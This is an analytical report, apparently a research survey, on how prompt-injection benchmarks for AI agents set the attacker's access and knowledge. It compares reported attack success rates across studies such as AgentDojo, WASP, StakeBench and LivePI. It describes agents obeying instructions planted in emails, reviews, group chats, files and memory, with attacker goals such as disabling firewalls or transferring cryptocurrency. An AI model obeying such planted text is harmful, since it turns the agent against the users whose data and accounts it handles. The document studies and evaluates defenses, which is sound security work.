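| Calendar event | Workspace | Delivery to an address | Strangers, if the calendar accepts everyone's invitations |
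| Shared document | Workspace | Delivery to an address, or membership required | Strangers for a new file; people with editing rights for an existing one |
| Subject line of an incoming payment | Banking | Transaction required | Anyone who pays the user |
| Bill saved as a file | Banking | Relationship required | A company whose bill the user saves |
| Web page linked in a Slack channel | Slack | Owner only for an existing site; open submission for a new one | The site's owner |

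A stranger could realistically place text in a payment. Positive Security and Blue41 both got text to real banks' assistants this way, although the text AgentDojo puts in the payment is too long for many payment systems. The bill is harder to use, because even if a fake one arrived by email, the user would have to save it among the files the agent reads and then ask the agent to pay it. A notice from the user's landlord would also be hard to use, because a stranger would have to pass as the landlord.

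Debenedetti and colleagues describe the attacks in the Slack suite as text planted in web pages. The attacker therefore needs control of a page but no access to Slack, although the suite's name suggests posting in a company's workspace, which would require membership. In an example that Bhagwatkar and colleagues print, a coworker called Bob has posted a link to a news site, the user asks for a summary of the article, and the planted text follows the article. The difficult part for an attacker is getting somebody in the workspace to share the link, which Bob always does in the benchmark.

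The 92% success rate on this suite, the highest in the original study, therefore doesn't measure what a workspace member could do by posting a message. To estimate from it what a stranger could do with a new website, we would also need to know how often employees share links to such sites and ask an agent to read them.

### How the mix of slots changes the overall rate

AgentDojo's headline rate averages over suites with very different slots, so it depends on each suite's weight. The original version had 629 tests, 240 of them in the workspace suite. A later version by Debenedetti and colleagues has 14 attacker goals in that suite instead of six, which raises the workspace tests to 560 and the total for the original four suites to 949, the number that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used.

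They tested GPT-4o without a defense, using an attack text that names the tool the agent should call:

| Suite | Tests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 560 | 11.6% |
| Travel | 140 | 26.9% |
| Banking | 144 | 37.7% |
| Slack | 105 | 60.6% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an overall rate of 34.2%, which is the plain average of the four suites. Weighting every test equally gives about 23%. Both are correct, but neither describes a particular company's agent. A company whose agent reads only mail, calendars and documents would learn more from the 11.6% figure.

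The workspace suite, which has several slots that strangers can reach, also has the lowest attack success rate. The suites also differ in their user tasks and attacker goals, so this doesn't show that such slots are safer. Still, an average over all four suites would exaggerate how well these attacks worked through an inbox or a calendar.

Other versions of AgentDojo are in use, including the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which fixes bugs and removes low-quality tasks. An AgentDojo score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version, the attack text and the method of averaging.

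### Agent Security Bench and the attacker's tool

Some benchmark results don't depend on planted text. In Agent Security Bench, an agent must plan a task in at least two steps and choose tools for each step. The attacker tries to make the agent call a particular tool, and the benchmark counts any call to that tool as a successful attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan. In their example, a user asks a financial agent to assess the risks of investing in a new sector. The agent plans to fetch market data and then use a portfolio tool. The benchmark's software then inserts a tool called "LoanFraud" into both steps, as if the agent had chosen it.

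When the researchers removed this step and let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%, according to their summary. That comparison isn't quite like for like. The first figure comes from a run with a defense that puts markers around tool outputs, while the second comes from a run with no defense. The detailed results allow a fairer comparison:

| Model, without a defense | Attacker's tool forced into the plan | Agent chooses its own tools |
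|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 10.8% |

The flaw thus accounts for most of GPT-4o's original rate, but much less of the other two models' rates. The model and the attack stayed the same between the two columns, so GPT-4o's rate fell because the benchmark no longer determined part of the attacker's choice.

Llama's remaining 52.9% may not measure how often it obeys planted text either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues noticed that Llama tends to call every available tool at every step, which would include the attacker's. Testers could check for this by measuring how often a model calls the attacker's tool when there is no planted text, then comparing that rate with the one under attack.

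Even the corrected test assumes the attacker has a lot of access, because the attacker's tool is still on the list of tools offered to the agent. The 9.3% therefore applies only where somebody has already installed that tool.

### AgentDojo and the missing bill

The flaws that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in AgentDojo mostly affect a different score, utility under attack, which is the share of tests in which the agent completes the user's task despite planted text.

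In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The planted text replaced the items, the total and the payment details, leaving little more than the heading, so no agent could have paid the bill even if it ignored the attacker. The repaired version keeps the bill intact and adds the planted text at the end. This also matches what an attacker could do if they can add text to a record but can't edit what is already there.

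The scoring also had a problem. When the user asked the agent to send a summary to a colleague, Alice, the benchmark checked that Alice's inbox had grown by exactly one message. An agent that also sent her the attacker's link would fail this check, although it had done what the user asked. Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed such checks to test the content.

The paper's example of this problem is puzzling because the agent sends Alice only the attacker's link and gives the summary to the user. The paper reports that the repaired check counts this run as a success. If so, the new scoring may be slightly too lenient.

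GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19% after placement and scoring were repaired. The Slack suite gained the most, rising from 65% to 85%. The other three models tested gained between 8 and 12 points overall. We would expect repairs to the test to raise all four models' scores by similar amounts.

Utility under attack records whether the agent did the user's task, and an agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. The higher score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o resists planted text any better. A low score can also come from an agent that ignored the attacker but had no bill to pay.

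The repairs also change the measured effect of a defense. Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a "sanitizer", a second model that rewrites each tool output to remove suspicious instructions. On the original benchmark, it cut attack success to almost nothing and appeared to raise GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 68.0%. On the repaired benchmark, the difference in utility is less than half a point, so most of the sanitizer's apparent help with users' tasks came from flaws in the original test.

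Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using the scores from *InjecAgent* or Agent Security Bench. They object to *InjecAgent* mainly because it doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a defense that blocked everything would get a perfect score. They recommend their repaired version of AgentDojo, with stronger attacks.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

An outsider who is allowed to write in a field still needs to know what to write. Benchmarks often supply this knowledge as well as the access, and an unrealistic amount of it can go unnoticed when the slot is realistic.

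In *InjecAgent*, about 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked details that the tool needed, so the researchers added them. This was reasonable, because an attack that fails due to a missing detail isn't evidence that the model resisted. But some of the finished instructions contain the user's account number, which a stranger posting a review wouldn't normally have.

AgentDojo's standard attack text addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user, also by name. Debenedetti and colleagues tested what these names are worth with GPT-4o:

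| What the text contains | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% |
| The correct user and model | 47.7% |
| The wrong user | 23.2% |
| The wrong model | 23.7% |

Supplying the names therefore inflates the result by only about two points. Some assumptions about what an attacker knows are harmless, but identifying them requires a test like this one. The study has no equivalent test for tool names, which some AgentDojo attacks also use.

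Some tests also let the attacker see how the defense responds. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, none of the standard attacks got past Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitizer. They then tried a set of more deceptive texts, followed by an automated attack that used information about the defense and its response to each attempt to improve over up to ten rounds. Together, these attacks brought the total success rate to 30%. This is a sensible way to find a defense's weak points, but a stranger who emails an employee wouldn't normally see how the company's filter handled the message.

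### The March 2026 competition

The largest public test of this kind gave attackers more knowledge than any of these benchmarks does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

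Participants controlled a fixed part of one source, such as an email or a file. They could read the whole earlier conversation, including which tools the agent had used. They also knew the exact action they had to cause, down to the tool call and its arguments. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker's text is in a marketing email. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A real sender of marketing emails wouldn't know that the other message existed.

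Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are more permissive than real ones. An outsider would need separate research to learn details such as a particular email's identifier or the names of the agent's tools.

They chose slots that an attacker could "plausibly control", but these too require different kinds of access. The slots range from pull request descriptions, which need only an ordinary account, to configuration files, paid advertisements and the sidebars of other people's web pages. The overall success rates combine results from all of these slots.

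Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models in the competition, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. That total includes attempts that participants chose not to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response. Of the about 68,000 attempts they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn. That is reasonable in one respect, since a real outsider would know less and have less control over where the text is placed. It is less convincing for the percentages, because the attempts include those of beginners, whose failures lower the average. Most scenarios also counted an attack as a failure if it did the damage but left a sign of itself in the agent's final reply. A skilled attacker who didn't mind being noticed later could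 do better than 8.5%.

Participants could also retry freely. An attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. In the competition, those attempts took only time. An outsider would have to place 100 texts, get them past any filter and have the agent read each one.

### Papers that assume control of the source

Some recent studies assume that the attacker controls a source. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker to replace the entire content of one source that the agent retrieves, "e.g., an email body, a web page, or a document". Its threat model treats the three as equivalent, although the email is the only one an outsider could write without the owner's access or permission to edit.

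The attacker in Chen and colleagues' threat model can't see the user's request or the system's instructions, which participants in the competition effectively could. But the attacker can watch the agent's tool calls and their results, which an outsider could rarely do inside another company. A threat model can therefore look modest while still granting information that is just as hard to get as what it withholds.

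Bhagwatkar and colleagues' threat model covers a malicious email, a compromised database and an unsafe outside service. They treat every tool output as potentially hostile, which is a sound rule for a defense that can't know where the next attack will come from. But as a description of attackers, it doesn't distinguish someone who has broken into a database from someone who has sent an email.

Better labels for attacks won't fill this gap unless they record who could have written the text. Chang and colleagues applied their nine-part taxonomy to nine benchmarks and found that 13% of the possible pairs of categories had no test in any of them. Adding tests for those pairs would not supply that information. The label for trusted sources was unknown for AgentDojo, and it would be hard to assign in the competition too, because the competition's threat model specifies what the attacker controls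 but not which sources the agent's owner trusts.

These assumptions can carry over into system cards, in which AI laboratories describe their tests of a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the competition's scenarios, and the organizers share attack data with the laboratories whose models they tested. Dziemian and colleagues also mention that evaluations of leading models have used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. If a system card quotes a rate from a test like this one, the rate applies to an informed attacker whose text is already in front of the model. To judge how well a stranger would do, a reader would need the card to specify which field held the text, who could write there in the real product, and how many attempts the attacker had.

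## Benchmarks that limit the attacker to ordinary users' access

A few recent benchmarks specify what an ordinary user of a site could write and limit the attacker to that or little more, which addresses the problem of slots that only an owner could fill. But as in most benchmarks, the user's request nearly always leads the agent to the planted text, so the results mostly estimate P(followed) × P(takes effect).

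### WASP and an ordinary account on GitLab

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier tests of web agents often gave the attacker too much access. For example, someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect customers' card numbers directly, so they don't need to hijack an agent.

A benchmark from Meta runs private copies of GitLab and of a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker can open issues and post comments on GitLab, and write posts and comments on the forum. They can't change a page's layout, create pop-ups, edit other people's comments or see how the agent works. This is open submission if the GitLab project accepts issues from anyone.

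The attacker has 21 possible goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on the forum. They include deleting the user's project, adding an access key the attacker controls, and posting an insult in the user's name. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two simple user requests, such as upvoting a post, and with two styles of planted text, which gave 84 tests. For each run, a language model judged whether the planted text had diverted the agent from the user's request, and an automatic check of the site's final state determined whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal.

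| Model | Defense | Diverted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Warning in the agent's instructions | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Warning | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Warning | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Training to give tool output low priority | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Across all 13 combinations of model, agent software and defense, planted text diverted the agent in 16.7% to 85.7% of tests, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 16.7%. The conference abstract by Evtimov and colleagues reports partial success in up to 86% of cases. That figure comes from o1 alone, which was diverted in 72 of its 84 tests and completed the attacker's goal in 14.

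Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security through incompetence". The agents were poor at using websites even without planted text. Five of the setups completed between 2% and 21% of ordinary tasks on the same two sites. The o1 agent did best on those tasks and also completed the most attacks. The researchers followed GPT-4o's actions step by step and found that it started on the attacker's task in nearly half of the cases, but then often made mistakes or returned to the user's task.

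Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they could raise or lower the completion rate because they are better both at finishing long tasks and at ignoring planted instructions. Nikolić and colleagues found that the original attacks no longer worked on recent models, but they tested only the GitLab half of the benchmark. In November, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*) ran 84 WASP tests covering both sites, mainly to evaluate a defense, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time on ordinary agents that used only a browser, and 16.2% on agents that could also call the site's programming interface.

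The benchmark's attacks therefore still work on some current agents. But the headline rates in the November study don't separate runs where the agent was only diverted from runs where it completed the attacker's task, so it's unclear from them whether agents now finish more of the attacker's tasks than they did in 2025.

None of the attacks succeeded against Chow and colleagues' defense. Their agent writes a complete program for the user's task before it opens the site, so planted text can change the values the program handles but can't add new actions. The researchers had to prepare an interface for each site by hand. The defense also doesn't cover text that changes the outcome of the task without adding actions, for example by steering a purchase toward a different product.

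WASP's attacker has realistic access but often knows more than an outsider would, because the planted text in the main tests refers to the user's exact request. WASP also tests a generic version of the text on two models. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the share of diverted runs fell from 50.0% to 32.1%, and the share of completed attacks fell from 3.6% to zero. With GPT-4o, the share of diverted runs fell from 22.6% to 7.1%, while completed attacks stayed at one in 84 tests. An outsider could perhaps guess that somebody will comment on a new issue, so the realistic figures probably lie between the results for the two versions.

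The user also always sends the agent to the attacker's own issue or post, although the agent can complete one of the GitLab tasks without reading the issue's description.

### StakeBench and the reviewers and sellers of an online shop

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents StakeBench, which uses a simulated online shop. The attacker can write product reviews, set the ratings attached to them, and supply the product data a seller would normally provide. They can't alter a page's structure, add pop-ups, change the user's request or the agent's instructions, or tamper with the browser, the shop's servers or its payment system.

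Some of these permissions belong to reviewers and others to sellers. A reviewer needs an account and perhaps a purchase, while a seller needs the marketplace's approval. The overall success rates combine the two, so they don't show what a reviewer alone could achieve.

Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 also judged, separately, whether the agent had carried out the attacker's aim and whether the attack had disrupted the user's task. Its judgments about the attacker's aim agreed with those of human annotators 90.66% of the time.

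| Agent | Model | Attacker's aim achieved | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

The table is based on the 1,872 attacked runs that used planted text, out of 3,168 in the study. These runs come from 13 of the 22 attack templates. In the other nine templates, which Wang and colleagues include only for reference, the attacker writes directly in the user's request.

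In the reference runs, attacks placed in the user's own request succeeded between 76.85% and 92.28% of the time. Success rates were lower when the attacker was limited to reviews, ratings and product data, but still above 40% for every agent. The comparison gives only a rough measure of the effect of much greater access, because the two groups of templates have different mixes of goals.

Attacks aimed at the shopper achieved their goal in about half the runs but disrupted the shopper's task in fewer than a fifth. A shopper who receives the product they ordered may have no reason to suspect that the agent also disclosed their address.

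Wang and colleagues tested an attack that tries to make the BrowserUse agent buy a product the attacker prefers, and varied where the agent started. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started at the shop's home page and had to complete the full task, and 97.2% of the time when it started directly at the planted text. The researchers concluded from records of the runs that agents starting at the home page sometimes failed before they reached the text.

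If the agent was equally likely to follow the text in both cases, we can estimate how often it got that far:

P(read) ≈ 0.708 / 0.972 ≈ 0.73

The 70.8% therefore reflects both the agent's ability to navigate the shop and its tendency to follow the text it reads there. Wang and colleagues infer that their rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, which would reach the text more often. This inference holds only if more capable agents are no better at resisting the text.

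In another test, the same attack worked 70.83% of the time on BrowserUse and 79.17% on NanoBrowser when the attacker's preferred product was in the category the user was shopping for, but only 30.56% and 27.78% when it was in a different one. A reviewer can match the category without any private information, because an agent that reads a review of headphones is probably shopping for headphones. A stranger sending email would find it much harder to guess the task.

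Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents notice a mismatch between a review and its star rating. When the rating contradicted a malicious review, the attack's success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% on GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noticing the mismatch isn't much of a defense, because the person who writes the review also chooses the rating and can make the two match.

These rates apply to carefully chosen attacks under conditions that favored the attacker. The researchers discarded many templates after trial runs on other models, partly because those templates were unrealistic, duplicated others or were hard to score. The user's request also authorized the agent to complete purchases, and the user couldn't intervene after the task began.

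### LivePI and real accounts

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent, on a real server in May. The agent had working test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker can send an email, post in a group chat, publish a web tutorial or a code repository, or supply a file on the agent's machine, but can't write the owner's request or the agent's standing instructions.

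The attacker has five goals: to send out information about the user's wallet, turn off the server's firewall and updates, run an untrusted script, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency. An attack counts as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged each run, and the researchers also checked concrete effects such as sent emails and wallet transactions.

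The benchmark has 169 cases on seven surfaces, counting the three chat services separately. This table groups the chat services in one row. The second column is a judgment about access, and the last row is derived from the figures above it.

| Surface (cases) | What an outsider needs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | Membership of the group | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
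| Email (50) | The agent's email address | 2% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Web tutorial (50) | A page, and a user who chooses it | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Local file (50) | Someone to put the file on the machine | 0% | 30% | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| Code repository (4) | A repository, and a user who installs from it | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All (169) | | 10.7% | 29.6% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 16.6% |
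| All except group chats (154) | | 1.9% | 22.7% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of surfaces. For example, 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures were in group chats.

**Group chats.** The attacker addressed the agent by name in a group message, and the owner didn't have to ask the agent anything. Under OpenClaw's default setting, any member of a group can do this, including someone whose account was never linked to the agent and who can't message it privately. The software passed the message to the model in the same form as a request from the owner, whereas it labeled emails and web pages as tool output.

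The attacker therefore acted more like a second user than like a stranger whose text the agent finds during a task. Zhao and colleagues identify the way the software handles group messages as one main cause of the 100% rate, which would explain why the choice of model made no difference.

The benchmark starts with the attacker already in the group, so an outsider's chance of success is roughly their chance of getting in. Joining a company's Slack channel requires an invitation or a shared channel, and joining a private WhatsApp or Telegram group normally requires a member to add the person or pass on a link. Some community groups are open to anyone. Unless the owner changes the default, adding an agent to a group in effect lets every current and future member give it instructions.

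**Email** is the surface closest to what a stranger could do, and attacks through it succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. The user asked the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, so an attacker's email only had to reach the inbox and be one of those five. The account was a real Gmail account, so its spam filter could have stopped some messages, but the success rate doesn't distinguish those from messages the agent read and ignored.

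**Local files.** The file was a to-do list that the researchers had already placed on the agent's machine. They suggest that a real one might arrive through a shared folder, but the benchmark doesn't test that step. The user then asked the agent to complete the items in order. Carrying out a planted item was therefore close to what the user had asked for, which may help explain why GLM-5 did so in half of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, so an agent could evidently tell the planted item from the user's request.

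Anyone can publish a tutorial or a repository, but the user in these tests had already chosen the attacker's page or package. There were only four repository cases, and they aren't prompt injection in the sense used here, because the harmful code ran when the agent imported the package, without the model having to follow a planted instruction.

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten styles of planted text from 77 after trial runs, so the rates don't describe an average attempt. They also tested a defense that screens the agent's input and checks each action before it happens. It stopped every attack on GPT-5.3-Codex and interrupted only nine of 899 actions in ordinary tasks, but the researchers had written its rules with these attacks in mind.

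### AutoRedClaw's rules for a realistic attacker

Writing realistic cases by hand is slow, and benchmarks quickly become outdated. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates the user's task, the attack and the simulated websites. Because the model sees the whole scenario, it could easily give the attacker knowledge or access that no real attacker would have, so the researchers gave it rules about both.

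The attacker must have a believable way to place the text. They can post a comment, buy an advertisement, upload a file, provide an outside document or send an email. They can't edit a trusted company's website, a private application or an email written by an innocent user. If a scenario requires the attacker to have broken into such a source, it must explain how.

The attacker can use only knowledge they could plausibly have, including public information about common applications and agents, and anything visible in the place where they write. They can't use the user's private emails and documents, login codes, the agent's hidden instructions, or details of its tools and defenses. They can use an order number, for example, only if the source they control would reveal it.

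These rules restrict what the attacker can know more than most benchmarks covered so far. They would rule out the *InjecAgent* attacks that contain the user's account number, unless the attacker had a believable way to learn it. They allow slightly more access than this report's definition of an outsider, because they also permit a compromised third-party integration, which would require special access to one of the victim's suppliers.

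It's also hard to know how well the generated cases obey the rules, because none of the four later checks that each case must pass tests whether a real person could have placed the text. The checks confirm that the benchmark can score the attack, that the agent would come across the text during its task, that the attacker's goal isn't already met at the start, and that the attack works on a trial agent.

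The resulting benchmark has 330 cases. In 150 of them, outside content is designed to make the agent save malicious instructions in its persistent files, such as its memory. Another 150 begin with those files already altered, so the rule about believable placement has little effect on them. The remaining 30 are ordinary prompt injections, in which the agent reads the planted text and acts on it in the same session.

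In those 30 cases, attacks succeeded seven times (23.3%) on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and five times (16.7%) on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few cases, the difference means little. Claude Code also completed the user's task in only 36.7% of cases, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so some attacks on it may have failed because the agent was performing poorly overall.

The trial run inflates all of these rates, since Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of the attacks that tried to alter the agent's files had passed the trial run. On the finished benchmark, attacks of this kind succeeded against the same agent and model 81.3% of the time. The gap shows how much the selection matters, though 20.1% isn't a fair estimate of the model's weakness either, because some rejected cases were broken.

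### What the rates have in common

The next table gathers the results for attackers with limited access. For LivePI, it includes only email and group chats.

| Study | Attacker | Agents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | User of GitLab or a forum | Web agents with 2024–2025 models | 0–16.7% completed |
| Chow and colleagues | The same | Ordinary web agents with 2026 models | 16.2% and 25.5% |
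| Wang and colleagues | Reviewer or seller in a shop | Two browser agents with 2025 models | 41.67–68.59% |
| Zhao and colleagues, email | Anyone who knows the address | OpenClaw with five models | 2–20% |
| Zhao and colleagues, group chats | Member of the group | OpenClaw with five models | 100% |
| Li and colleagues, ordinary cases | Sender, commenter or similar | Codex and Claude Code | 16.7% and 23.3% |

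These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the surfaces. The shop reviews have a much higher rate than the emails, but the attacker's goal in the emails was something like turning off a firewall, while in some of the reviews it was only to get the agent to buy a slightly different product. The models also differ, and the shop and email studies have none in common. WASP used simple attacks written by hand, while the other three benchmarks used attacks selected after trial runs, and AutoRedClaw kept only attacks that had already worked.

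Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. LivePI tested each model against the same five attacker goals by email and in group chats. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 2% of the time in one and 100% in the other. Much of the risk came from how the software treated each channel.

Still, every study found at least one agent that often followed instructions in an ordinary user's text. Each study's highest success rate was at least 16.7%, the figure for agents that could barely use a website. Limiting the attacker's access doesn't by itself make success rare once the agent has read the text. However, Claude Opus 4.6 followed none of the 50 planted tutorials and only one of the 50 emails.

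The one email that succeeded in 50 different cases could mean that every such email has about a 2% chance of working, or that one combination of style and goal works nearly every time and the other 49 never do. The second possibility would be worse for defenders, because an attacker who found that combination could send that email to everyone who uses the same agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty in their rates clearer.

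## Whether tests should assume write access

Researchers disagree about how much access a prompt injection test should give the attacker. Some limit the attacker to places where an outsider could write, so that the results reflect real risk. Others let the attacker write anywhere the agent reads, because a defense should still work if the barriers that keep outsiders from writing to a field fail.

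### The argument for limiting the attacker

The argument for limiting access runs as follows:

1. People read a published attack success rate as an estimate of the risk of using an agent.
2. Outsiders can cause harm only through slots they can write to.
3. Outsiders can't write to many of the slots in current benchmarks.
4. Published rates therefore misstate the risk from outsiders.

In StakeBench, Wang and colleagues limit the attacker to reviews, ratings and sellers' product data. They argue that a benchmark measures a "substantially inflated threat surface" if it lets the attacker change the agent's standing instructions or add arbitrary elements to a page. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, a different team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes that letting the attacker modify the environment arbitrarily helps to validate defenses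 but "overstates the attacker's capabilities".

Neither paper offers evidence about how people read success rates. But StakeBench aims for rates that are "meaningful for deployment planning", so at least some benchmark builders invite readers to treat the rates as measures of risk. StakeBench limits the attacker's access, but this only partly justifies that reading, because the user's request still sends the agent toward the planted text.

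There is better evidence that many slots are closed to outsiders. The *InjecAgent* paper names 11 slots, and only the owner could write to five of them.

However, tests that use slots closed to outsiders don't necessarily make published success rates too high. Suppose that 60 of a benchmark's 100 tests use closed slots, and attacks succeed in 10% of them. The other 40 use open slots, and attacks succeed in 50% of those. The overall rate is 26%, about half the rate for the slots that outsiders can use. Showing that closed slots inflate a result requires success rates by slot, which most benchmarks don't report.

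### Attackers who aren't outsiders

A company also has to worry about dishonest employees, thieves with stolen accounts and hostile suppliers. These attackers may make fewer attempts than strangers but have a much better chance each time. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

Σ nₖ × pₖ

where nₖ is the number of attempts by attackers of kind k, and pₖ is P(harm) for each attempt. In an invented example, strangers make 1,000 attempts with a 0.01% chance each, and thieves with stolen employee accounts make two attempts with a 20% chance each. We would expect 0.1 successes a year from the strangers and 0.4 from the thieves. A test that covered only strangers would miss four-fifths of the risk.

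The operator of a malicious tool server has even more access, yet some defenses that distrust nearly all text exclude this attacker. For example, *ROPE* (2026) trusts three origins and treats everything else the agent reads as open to injection, but it assumes no tools or tool descriptions are malicious. The attacker could also be a company that provides a service to the agent, a case that *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines.

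These attackers are a reason to run several limited tests instead of one. A company could separately test attacks by a stranger, an employee and the operator of a malicious server, letting each attacker write only to the slots they could reach. Combining the results into one rate would count a stranger's success through a review the same as a server operator's success through a tool, and the rate would again be hard to interpret.

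### Outside text that ends up in trusted places

A more serious objection is that an outsider's text can end up in a slot the outsider could never write to directly. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *DualView*, call one version of this "stored" prompt injection. It can happen in ordinary work:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize market news and save notes in a file.
2. The agent reads a web page that contains planted text and copies some of it into the notes.
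3. The agent later opens the notes for another task.
4. The software treats the notes as trusted, including the planted text.

A tester who checked only who can edit the file would put it in the owner-only class and set a stranger's P(placed) to zero. The actual chance depends on the copying:

P(in file) = P(on page) × P(agent reads page, given on page) × P(agent copies text, given it reads page)

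Some existing defenses against planted text use two models, and the one that chooses the tool calls sees only symbols in place of untrusted text. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier versions of this design track untrusted text only inside the agent's context, so the protection is lost once the agent saves the text to a file. DualView extends the tracking to the user's files, command line, network and other agents. When the agent reopens the file, it still sees symbols, while people and ordinary programs see the original words. In the researchers' tests, DualView blocked every attack, including the stored ones, and the agent remained almost as useful as without it.

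Chang and colleagues describe DualView as the first benchmark to focus explicitly on whether planted text arrives from a trusted source. The other benchmarks they examined therefore provide little evidence about planted text from trusted sources.

Software can also put outsiders' text in a trusted place without the agent copying anything. The personal agent OpenClaw used to put contact names, fields from contact cards and location labels into the body of the prompt. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an update moved them to a separate channel for untrusted data. The security firm Imperva, which disclosed the problem, found the same pattern in other personal assistants.

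An outsider's text can also reach an agent through the user, who may copy it from a document or message when the agent asks for clarification. Siegel (2026), in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, reports that agents often treat the user's reply as part of the task regardless of where its content came from.

Attacks can succeed much more often when their text is in a place the agent trusts. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, poisoning any one of three parts of OpenClaw's lasting state (capabilities, identity or knowledge) raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. The higher rates are for text already in place, so they don't show how often an outsider could put it there.

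The argument for limited tests can still hold despite this objection if "slots they can write to" includes slots that outsiders' text can reach through copying. But the argument is then harder to apply, because a tester has to trace how agents, programs and people move text. A tester who misses a route will wrongly conclude that outsiders can't reach a slot.

### The argument for worst-case tests

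The argument for giving the attacker access to everything starts from the defender's uncertainty:

1. A defender can't know in advance which tool output contains planted text.
2. The barriers that keep outsiders out of a field change with its settings and with the attacker's effort.
3. A defense should therefore treat every tool output as hostile, and a test should plant text anywhere the agent reads.

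Bhagwatkar and colleagues take this view and treat every tool output as potentially hostile. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) go further and assume the attacker knows the model's weights, any filters around it and everything in the context window. They call delivery of the text "an orthogonal problem" and acknowledge that assuming full knowledge of the context window is "often unrealistic".

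A defender can know which fields an outsider could have written, even though nobody can tell in advance which email will contain planted text. For example, a payer can't put a sentence in a payment's date, so not all fields are equally likely to contain planted text.

The claim that barriers change is stronger. An employee can reopen a calendar to strangers by changing one setting, and a persistent attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, we would expect 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that some cases were much harder to attack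 than others, but an attacker was still about 13 times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts as with one.

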